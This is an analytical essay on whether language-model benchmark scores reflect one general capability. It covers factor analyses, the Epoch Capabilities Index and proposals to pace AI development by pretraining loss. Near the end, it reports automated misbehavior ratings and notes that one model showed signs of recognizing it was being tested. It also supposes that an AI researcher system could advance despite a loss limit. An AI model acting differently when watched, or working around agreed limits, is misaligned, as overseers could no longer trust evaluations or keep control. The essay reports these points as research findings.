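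The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all the leaderboard tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Many of the models were also closely related. Ilić printed the scores of 25 randomly chosen models, and at least four had "Llama", the name of Meta's model, in their names.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models, discarded 85 percent as too similar to others, and analyzed the remaining 591 models' scores on 12 tests. A general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation, and there was a second factor for reading, writing and knowledge of particular subjects. They had expected a separate factor for fluid reasoning, as in people, but didn't find one. They thought this might be because their tests of it were "at best, acceptable".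 The general factor was weaker than in the 2023 study, but the tests were also different, so removing similar models may not be the reason.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, were more interested in prediction. They collected benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer built in the same way. The first component captured nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three captured about 97 percent. Within each family, a model's score on the first component closely followed a simple equation:

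score = θ × log(C) + ν

C is the amount of computation used in training, roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) times the amount of training text. Because of the logarithm, every tenfold increase in C adds the same amount to the score. θ determines that amount, and ν sets the family's starting level. Families differ in both, so some get much more ability than others from the same amount of computation.

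The smaller components were useful too. Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations only to weaker models, then used benchmark scores to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. The predictions were accurate, and programming ability mattered most. A dimension that accounts for little of the variation in a set of tests can still matter a great deal for a particular job.

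The general factor also appears in newer models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75 percent of the variation. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor.

They then gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. One of the three was a matrix test, in which the test-taker works out which pattern is missing from a grid. When the patterns were images, the models' scores correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only weak evidence. But most benchmarks in these studies are text, and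 a wider range of tests might well give a weaker general factor.

### Size and release date

The general factor might simply reflect differences in model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, makes this argument using 4,395 models and 19 tasks, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each model's score on each task from its number of parameters and looked at the errors, which show whether the model did better or worse than its size predicted. The errors still correlated, at 0.48 on average, and the largest eigenvalue fell by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34.

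Model size explains part of the general factor but apparently not most of it. An average correlation of 0.48 across 19 tasks still implies that the first component explains at least 51 percent of the variance. But the number of parameters is only a rough measure of scale. Two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text, and the one trained on more will usually do better on most tasks. Controlling for total training computation might therefore weaken the correlations further.

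Kearns also argues from a comparison of statistical models of the scores. In a standard factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation explained by all the factors together. Kearns's preferred analysis includes each language model's size and assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near 100 percent. In this analysis, the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 36 percent. Kearns concludes that including size shows that the single dominant factor is illusory.

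But Kearns also ran an analysis with the S-shaped curve and without size, and its two largest factors accounted for 41 and 37 percent. Adding size made almost no difference, so the curve must have split the dominant factor.

The curve has this effect because it changes the distances between models' scores. If B is a model's score as a fraction and c is the score it would get by guessing, the analysis replaces B with log((B − c)/(1 − B)), apart from some rescaling. On a yes-or-no test, where c is 0.5, an improvement from 95 to 99 percent then counts about five times as much as one from 70 to 74 percent. This weighting is sensible because the last few errors are often the hardest to eliminate. The analysis doesn't rule out a general factor, though. Kearns allowed the factors to correlate, and the three largest all rise with model size, so one general factor could again lie above them.

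Release date is another likely influence, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer examined this with 19 models that had scores on all five of these benchmarks:

- MMLU, the multiple-choice questions on many subjects
- GSM8K, word problems in grade-school math
- MATH, problems from math competitions
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- GPQA Diamond, science questions at the level of a PhD

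The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variation. To remove the effect of time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores on each benchmark by release date. The lines rose by between 9 points a year (MMLU) and 34 points a year (MATH). He then subtracted them from the scores to measure how much better or worse each model did than was typical for its date. The ten correlations between these remainders were all positive and averaged 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77 percent of the variation.

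Progress over time therefore can't be the whole explanation either. But developers often release a large and a small model at about the same time, and the large one usually does better on nearly every test. Subtracting the trend over time doesn't remove that difference. Krakauer adjusted for date but not size, and Kearns adjusted for size but not date, so it's unclear how much of the general factor would remain after adjusting for both.

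### Shared training and shared targets

Other influences are harder to subtract. Krakauer points out that language models train on overlapping collections of internet text. If one person has read a random tenth of an encyclopedia and another has read all of it, the second will do better on questions about every subject, even if each fact is unrelated to the others. If one had read only about law and the other only about chemistry, their scores would look much less like the product of a single ability. A general factor could therefore reflect how much of the same material each model has learned, as in Thomson's model of many small elements.

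Many developers build models by adjusting someone else's, which can exaggerate the correlations between benchmark scores. A hundred near-copies of a strong model and a hundred near-copies of a weak one provide little more information than the two original models. If the strong model is better at everything, scores on every pair of tests will correlate almost perfectly across the 200 copies.

Developers also aim at the same well-known benchmarks. A company with more money and staff can work on all of them at once, for example by collecting more practice problems in math, programming and science. Its model will then improve on every test, even if each improvement took separate work. Some models may even have been trained on the test questions. Models that are strong in some areas and weak in others may be missing from the data because, as Kearns notes, companies might release only the models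 that do well in the companies' internal tests.

The correlations are still real, so a buyer who knows that a model is good at math can reasonably expect it to be good at programming. But a large training budget can raise every score without creating one capacity that underlies them all, as with the rich orchestras described earlier.

### Whether the general factor has weakened

If developers have started to specialize, the general factor should have weakened, and Krakauer argues that it has. He divided the models into four periods and analyzed four of the benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

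| Period | Models | Average correlation | First-component share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

On his account, nearly every developer took the same approach in 2023, training larger networks on more text, so all abilities rose together. Developers then started trying different designs and training models for programming or long chains of reasoning, and the abilities began to improve at different rates.

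The fall to 64 percent is very weak evidence for this account, because the last period has only four models. Krakauer checked his other results by shuffling the scores on each test thousands of times, which removes any real relation between tests. With seven models and four tests, the shuffled scores produced a first-component share of 64 percent or more about one time in 20. With four models, they would reach that share more often. The figure for the last period is about what one might see if the tests were unrelated, but it would be just as wrong to conclude that the general factor had disappeared. Krakauer calls this result a descriptive observation.

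He puts more weight on a fall from 92 to 77 percent between the two middle periods, using all five benchmarks and seven models from each period. He says progress over time can't explain the fall, since models within a period are only a few months apart. But the first of these periods lasted 13 months and the second only six, so time could account for more of the variation in the first. Chance could also have contributed, because two tests with a true correlation of 0.9 will show a correlation of 0.71 or less in roughly one in ten samples of seven models.

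The first component's share of the variance can also fall without any specialization. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's overall quality, with a standard deviation of 3, and something specific to the test, with a standard deviation of 1. The variances are then 9 and 1, so any two tests correlate at 9/10 = 0.90, and the first component of five tests captures 92 percent of the variance.

Suppose the next group of models varies half as much in overall quality. That variance drops to 2.25, the correlation to 2.25/3.25 = 0.69, and the first-component share to 75 percent. This is almost the same fall as in Krakauer's data, although the test-specific differences between models haven't grown. The real models may well have become more alike in overall quality, because the second period was shorter and average scores rose from 59 to 80 percent, which left less room for models to score far above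 the average.

Krakauer also reports that the direction of the general factor, meaning the weights of the five tests in the first component, changed by 6.4 degrees when one model, DeepSeek V3, was added to the data. He suggests that models had begun to leave routine work to tools such as code interpreters, so the factor came to measure something different. But two sets of weights 6.4 degrees apart are nearly identical (the cosine of the angle is 0.994, where 1 is a perfect match), and a single unusual model is poor evidence of a change in the whole field.

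### What remains after removing the general factor

Krakauer also bases his case for specialization on the correlations that remain after he removes the general factor. If a single factor explained everything, he expected these correlations to be near zero, with no pattern to their signs. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average was −0.24. He infers that once the general factor is removed, getting better at one thing means getting worse at another.

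But the average would have been close to −0.24 whatever the models were like:

1. The five tests have almost equal weights in the first component, between 0.44 and 0.46. A model's score on the component is therefore practically the average of its five test scores, after putting them all on the same scale.
2. Removing the component means subtracting that average from each score. If a model's scores are 1.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.3 and 0.6, the average is 1.0 and the remainders are 0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.3 and −0.4. The remainders always add up to zero.
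3. A sum that is always zero has a variance of zero. The variance of a sum of five numbers is their five variances plus twice their ten covariances. If each remainder has variance v and the average covariance is w, then 5v + 20w = 0, so w = −v/4.
4. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives an average correlation of −1/4. For k tests, it is −1/(k − 1).

Random numbers would give the same result. The real average is −0.24 rather than −0.25 because the weights and variances are not exactly equal. So neither this average nor the fact that most of the correlations are negative is evidence that models trade one ability for another. Only differences among the pairs could be evidence of specialization.

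| Pair of tests | Correlation after removing the general factor |
|---|---|
| MATH and GPQA Diamond | 0.59 |
| GSM8K and HumanEval | 0.53 |
| MMLU and GSM8K | 0.01 |
| MMLU and GPQA Diamond | −0.15 |
| MMLU and MATH | −0.35 |
| MMLU and HumanEval | −0.40 |
| HumanEval and GPQA Diamond | −0.68 |
| GSM8K and GPQA Diamond | −0.80 |

Given the overall mean, the other two pairs, MATH with GSM8K and MATH with HumanEval, must average about −0.58. With 19 models, chance could easily move a correlation by 0.2 from its expected value of −0.25, but is unlikely to explain values as far away as 0.59 and −0.80. The pattern therefore seems real, with MATH and GPQA Diamond on one side and GSM8K and HumanEval on the other.

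Krakauer describes the first pair as tests of reasoning and the second as tests of execution, meaning step-by-step procedures. But each pair contains one of the two math tests. The split could also reflect difficulty, since GSM8K and HumanEval are easy and the other two tests are hard. A difference in difficulty can produce this pattern even if there is only one ability.

A middling model can look like a specialist in easy procedures because its scores are already near the maximum on easy tests but have barely begun to rise on hard ones. Suppose a weak, a middling and a strong model score 40, 85 and 95 percent on an easy test and 5, 20 and 60 percent on a hard one. The middling model is well above the halfway point between the other two on the easy test (67.5 percent) and well below it on the hard one (32.5 percent). One way to test this explanation would be to use an S-shaped curve like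 Kearns's before removing the general factor.

Krakauer reports that part of the pattern is stable. When he compared the two middle periods on four benchmarks, the correlations for four of the six pairs kept the same sign. But all four were negative, and the calculation makes correlations among four tests average about −1/3, so this much agreement isn't surprising. The correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was much less stable, falling from 0.92 to 0.13 between the two periods, each with only seven models.

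His shuffling test also doesn't rule out more than one factor. It kept the first component and rejected the second, whose eigenvalue would have had to exceed 1.48 to pass. But the five eigenvalues add up to 5 and the first was 4.50, so the other four shared only 0.50, and the second could not have passed even if it reflected a real factor.

### Intelligence or achievement

Even a strong general factor might reflect achievement, meaning how much a model has already learned, rather than intelligence. Ilić and Gignac raise this possibility and leave the question open. Intelligence tests are supposed to contain problems that are new to the test-taker, but a language model has read far more than any person and may have seen similar problems many times.

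Ilić and Gignac mention a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed in 2011, after IBM's Watson computer beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Experts would write a new IQ test for a computer. At the first level, programmers could supply data and methods to suit the test. At the second, the computer would have to use the methods it already had and organize the information itself. They suggest that language models have met the second standard to some extent, because developers know they shouldn't train models on the benchmarks. That seems generous given the studies Kearns cites, in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed how well models did.

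The tests could hardly have shown whether the general factor reflects reasoning ability or accumulated knowledge. They covered mainly knowledge, language and math, with none for short-term memory or mental speed. A model that had simply learned more from its training would do better on all of them, whether or not it could handle anything new. Model size accounted for about 25 percent of the variation in the general factor, with the largest gains below about 10 billion parameters. This doesn't settle the question either, because a larger network might reason better or just remember more.

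In the equation from Ruan and colleagues, a model's score depends on how much training it had (C) and how much its family gains from a given amount of training (θ and ν). The second is closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficiency of learning.

In Kearns's results, models that did better than expected for their size on one task tended to do so on the others, which hints that such efficiency may be general. If their developers had found a better way to train, one improvement raised many skills at once, as the unitary view predicts. But the developers may just have trained for longer, or on text more like the tests. To find out which, someone would have to change one part of a model's training, keep the rest the same, and see which scores rise.

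## Single-number measures of AI ability

Factor analysis works best on a complete table, with a score for every model on every test. AI researchers rarely have one, because they test most models on only a few of the available benchmarks. They also drop a benchmark once the best models get nearly everything right, so an old model and a new one may have no test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to put all these models on one scale. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score fitted from its results on many benchmarks.

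### How the index works

Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. If all the questions are about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a model that can answer one can answer most of them.

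The formula gives an S-shaped curve like the one in Kearns's analysis. The table below applies the formula to three invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 4, using the capabilities that Ho and colleagues estimated for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Capability | Easy test (D = 1.0) | Medium test (D = 2.3) | Hard test (D = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 99% | 30% | 0.4% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 99.8% | 70% | 2% |
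| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99.9% | 80% | 3% |

Only the medium test separates the models clearly. Suppose a new model takes just that test and scores 60 percent. Solving the formula for C gives 2.3 + log(0.6/0.4)/4, or about 2.40. The model should therefore score nearly 100 percent on the easy test and about 1 percent on the hard one.

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so Ho and colleagues had a computer search for the values that best reproduced the real scores. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of a complete table. The method works because some models took both an old benchmark and a new one. Their results show how much harder the new one is, which makes it possible to compare models that took only one of the two.

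The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The public index, which has no maximum, rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. A forum essay, *General capability*, compares the index to IQ because the size of a step on either scale depends on the statistical model. Going from 130 to 140 may not be the same gain in ability as going from 140 to 150.

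### What a good fit shows

The formula fits fairly well. It accounted for an average of 71 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. It also helps predict results outside the benchmark data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below a set level. The estimated capabilities accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of these times. For 18 separate benchmarks, the median share was 62 percent.

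A buyer can learn a good deal about a model from one number, but the formula assumes that one number is enough. If one model has a higher capability than another, the formula predicts that it will do better on every benchmark. It can't describe a model that programs superbly but misreads pictures. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability isn't really one number and say they chose the assumption mainly for simplicity.

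A formula like this can fit well even if models have specialties, because the models differ so much in overall quality. GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, would get about 6 percent on the medium test above, while GPT-5 would get 80 percent. A talent worth 10 points would be hard to notice next to a gap that large. The fit also looks somewhat better than it should because Ho and colleagues measured it on the same scores they had used to choose the values.

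The formula's errors are more informative about specialization. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images.

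A model's score also depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Ho and colleagues think theirs lean toward math and reasoning, and they point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would effectively double its weight. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may score low despite being very capable in its field. The index therefore measures breadth as well as skill, but only across the subjects people have chosen to test.

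### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of essentially the same data, limited to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model's score on it is roughly an average of its benchmark scores.

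Half is much less than the 90 percent that Krakauer found with five benchmarks, and the number of tests explains very little of the difference. If all tests correlate equally, a share of 90 percent across five tests implies a correlation of about 0.875, and 39 tests with that correlation would still have a share of 88 percent. A share of 50 percent across a few dozen tests means that the average correlation is at most about 0.5.

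The wider range of tasks is a more likely reason. Krakauer's five benchmarks are all text problems in math, science, programming or general knowledge, while Epoch AI's also include operating a computer, understanding videos and building factories in a video game. Leaving out benchmarks from before 2023 probably also removed many of the weakest models, and correlations are lower among models of similar overall quality. On the hardest benchmarks, most models score close to zero, so luck can account for much of the difference between their scores.

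Epoch AI then compared the components with those from random data of the same size. The second was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. These benchmarks had the largest weights in the second component:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work as an agent | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
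| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very advanced math | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

A model with a high score on this component is good at acting as an agent but weaker at vision and advanced math, relative to its general level. An Epoch AI employee recognized this pattern as typical of Anthropic's Claude models, which had the five highest scores, and Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The five lowest-scoring models were all from OpenAI and included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component isn't another measure of overall quality.

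Some negative values were bound to appear, as in Krakauer's analysis after he removed the general factor, so the minus signs are not evidence that getting better at office work makes a model worse at math. But the way the benchmarks split between positive and negative does need explaining. Missing data may have exaggerated the pattern. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models, and a Claude model's closest matches may often be other Claude models. However, the formula's prediction errors for Claude and Gemini come from real scores, and they show the same pattern.

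### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers do unrelated work to improve each one because customers want models that can do many things.

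AI has sometimes looked like a bundle of specialized skills and sometimes like one general capacity. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialized systems at many different language tasks.

Benchmark scores look almost the same whether AI systems have one general ability or separate skills. Suppose four developers spend money on programming and law. If the skills are separate, each score equals the amount the developer spent on that skill. If both skills depend on one ability, all the money improves that ability, and both scores equal half the developer's total spending.

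| Developer | Spent on programming | Spent on law | Contingent world: programming, law | Deep world: programming, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| D | 40 | 0 | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

Among the first three developers, the two skills correlate perfectly in both worlds, so only developer D distinguishes the two worlds. A company that sells general-purpose models has good reason not to behave like D.

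Anthropic has behaved a little like developer D by concentrating on programming and agents, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced math as a result. Epoch AI treats this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, which seems about right. In a purely deep world, one company's models shouldn't share particular strengths and weaknesses. But Claude's weaknesses are small compared with developer D's, so a mixture of the two worlds fits better than either extreme.

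Epoch AI suggests that AI developers' spending may be stronger evidence. Developers invest heavily in specialized data, including reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with automatic rewards) for particular industries. They would have less reason to do this if any good training data improved every skill. But practice in one industry might still transfer to others, and developers might be buying varied data because it improves a general ability.

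Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure that no model has trained on it, and checking whether its scores correlate with general capability. This is a good test because the two worlds should differ most on a skill that no developer has trained models for. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual. Benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make the contingent world look more likely than it is. The picture puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models come close to such a test. Scores on them hardly correlated with the models' benchmark average, but ten models are too few to show much.

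In a contingent world, where each gain requires separate investment, Epoch AI still expects AI to keep improving at most things, as long as developers can fund work on everything at once. An AI system that could do AI research might greatly reduce that investment by preparing the training for each skill itself, in which case a bundle of skills could still grow quickly.

### Pretraining loss as a common limit

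In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed tracking AI by pretraining loss, a number that doesn't depend on benchmarks. It measures a model's error in predicting text. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 25 percent has a loss of 1.39. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale, and researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

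Better prediction also lets text be stored in less space, so Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. He thinks the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from this one process. This is close to the unitary view, with loss as the measure of the underlying capacity.

OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki says that a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37 to 47 percent.

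Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, cautions that OpenAI had only a small amount of text that its models hadn't trained on, and that its models don't all divide text into tokens in the same way. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so a change in how a model divides text can change its loss even if it predicts the text equally well.

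The test text also came from OpenAI's own code. A model that gets better at predicting code may get better at predicting medical text too, but its loss on code can't show whether it does. Benchmarks have the same problem, because in both cases someone has to choose what to test the model on.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Perplexity is useful for this purpose because it summarizes broad ability in one number, takes longer to hit a ceiling than most benchmarks, and is available before the riskier later stages of training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki also named four problems with it, including that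 it leaves out advances made after pretraining.

### What loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, centered his December 4 reply on that omission. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. He supports this by comparing models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The figures below are from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article.

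| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so OpenAI's losses can't be compared with Anthropic's.)

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan, quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

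Anthropic's version of the index relies mostly on internal benchmarks, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, so outsiders can't check these scores directly. But Ho and colleagues' estimates from public data put the four OpenAI models in the same order, with GPT-4o at 1.77, GPT-4.5 at 2.09, o1 at 2.28 and o3 at 2.51. The timing also fits. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the public index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when leading developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's losses that almost all its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

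Loss and the index have agreed much better in 2026. 机器之心 gives both numbers for seven Anthropic models from that year, three of them unreleased:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
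| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The correlation between loss and the index is about −0.95, and the two measures rank only one pair of models differently. Some of this agreement must be due to time, since newer models usually have both better pretraining and better reinforcement learning. The index also doesn't rise by a consistent amount for a given fall in loss. 机器之心 cites METR's finding that the faster fall in OpenAI's loss since early 2026 didn't bring an equal acceleration in the index.

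Kaplan also worries that developers could deliberately make loss look worse and give up almost nothing, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to some tokens that do occur, yet it could be extremely capable.

### Whether loss and the index measure one capacity

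Kaplan's figures show that loss is not a complete measure of ability, but they don't rule out a single underlying capacity. Reinforcement learning might increase the same capacity in a different way. It might also teach a model to make better use of what it already has, as scratch paper lets a student do longer calculations without knowing any more arithmetic. Pachocki notes that writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, although reasoning models do much better on hard problems.

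On the bundle view, reinforcement learning improved o3's particular skills, such as math and programming, and the index rose because it contains many tests of them. Researchers can't rule this out from the index alone. Suppose a model scores 40 percent on each of ten benchmarks, six of which test math, programming or reasoning. If training raises those six scores to 70 percent and leaves the others unchanged, the average rises to 58 percent. Raising all ten scores by 18 points would produce the same average. The Epoch index isn't a simple average, but broad and narrow gains can also raise it by the same amount. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare o3 with GPT-4.5 on tasks that reinforcement learning didn't target.

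A single number is also a poor predictor of when particular skills will appear, even if it tracks a real capacity. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki could say that mathematical ability rose sharply at a loss of about 0.76, but only after it had happened.

Kaplan offers a reason to think pretraining builds something general. In his experience, models with stronger pretraining generalize more easily from training in good behavior. Anthropic put four models through the later stages of training in the same period and rated their misbehavior in automated tests. The ratings, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan considers this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of recognizing that it was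 being tested. If the pattern holds, pretraining may affect how broadly models generalize from what they learn later, much of it through reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which suggests that what a model learns in any one of them doesn't generalize very far.

For self-improving AI, the mixture could matter more than either number. Larsen and colleagues think it is plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to be trained further into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build smarter ones, even under a limit on loss. It would need only enough general ability to learn AI research, and could still be mediocre at subjects outside its training.

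## Specialist systems, general models and what training transfers

A model that does well on every benchmark may have been trained for each one. We learn more by finding out what a model was trained to do and then testing it on something else. Contests between specialist and general systems offer a rough version of this test, and controlled training experiments offer a better one.

While AlphaGo could play only Go, DeepMind's later program AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). It started with only the rules of each game and improved by playing against itself. At chess it beat Stockfish, a leading program with a great deal of hand-coded chess knowledge. DeepMind used the same general method for all three games but trained a separate network for each, and the one that played chess could not play Go.

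### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialist language model, o1-ioi, with the later, more general o3. To make o1-ioi, OpenAI gave its reasoning model o1 extra reinforcement learning on programming and designed a strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. OpenAI's software ran them on test inputs, grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups and chose up to 50 programs to submit.

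OpenAI gave o3 no such strategy. The model made about 1,000 attempts at each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. At the olympiad, o1-ioi had scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. On the same problems, o3 scored 396, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI also ran simulated contests from Codeforces, a programming competition site:

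| System | Codeforces rating | Share of competitors it beat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning training) | 808 | 11% |
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, without its contest strategy | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, with its contest strategy | 2214 | 98% |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8% |

o3 learned its own way of checking answers through reinforcement learning. On hard problems, it often wrote a slow but simple second program and compared its outputs with those of the first. This did much the same job as the checks OpenAI's engineers had designed for o1-ioi.

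But o3 had already practiced programming. Even o1 had learned to write and run code during training, and o3 trained with far more computing power. The contest is good evidence that a model can learn strategies that engineers would otherwise design by hand, but it isn't evidence of how well a model does in a subject it hasn't practiced.

Hand-built strategies can still help weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) got a gold-medal score at the 2025 olympiad from gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, using a similar method of grouping and ranking programs. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a system specialized for competitive programming at every stage, from the choice of practice problems to how the model revises its answers.

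### Mathematics and robots

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the disproof turned up while the company was evaluating an unreleased model, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have built a system for this problem. According to *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* (南, 2026), the model combined discrete geometry with algebraic number theory, two fields that researchers described as about as far apart as the marathon and the pole vault.

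In October OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the results cover most broad areas of mathematics. Very few people could do research in so many areas. OpenAI revealed little about how the model worked, and released its prompts for only ten of the proofs. But mathematics is one of the subjects developers most often use for reinforcement learning, so these results show great breadth within a subject the model had almost certainly practiced, and probably heavily.

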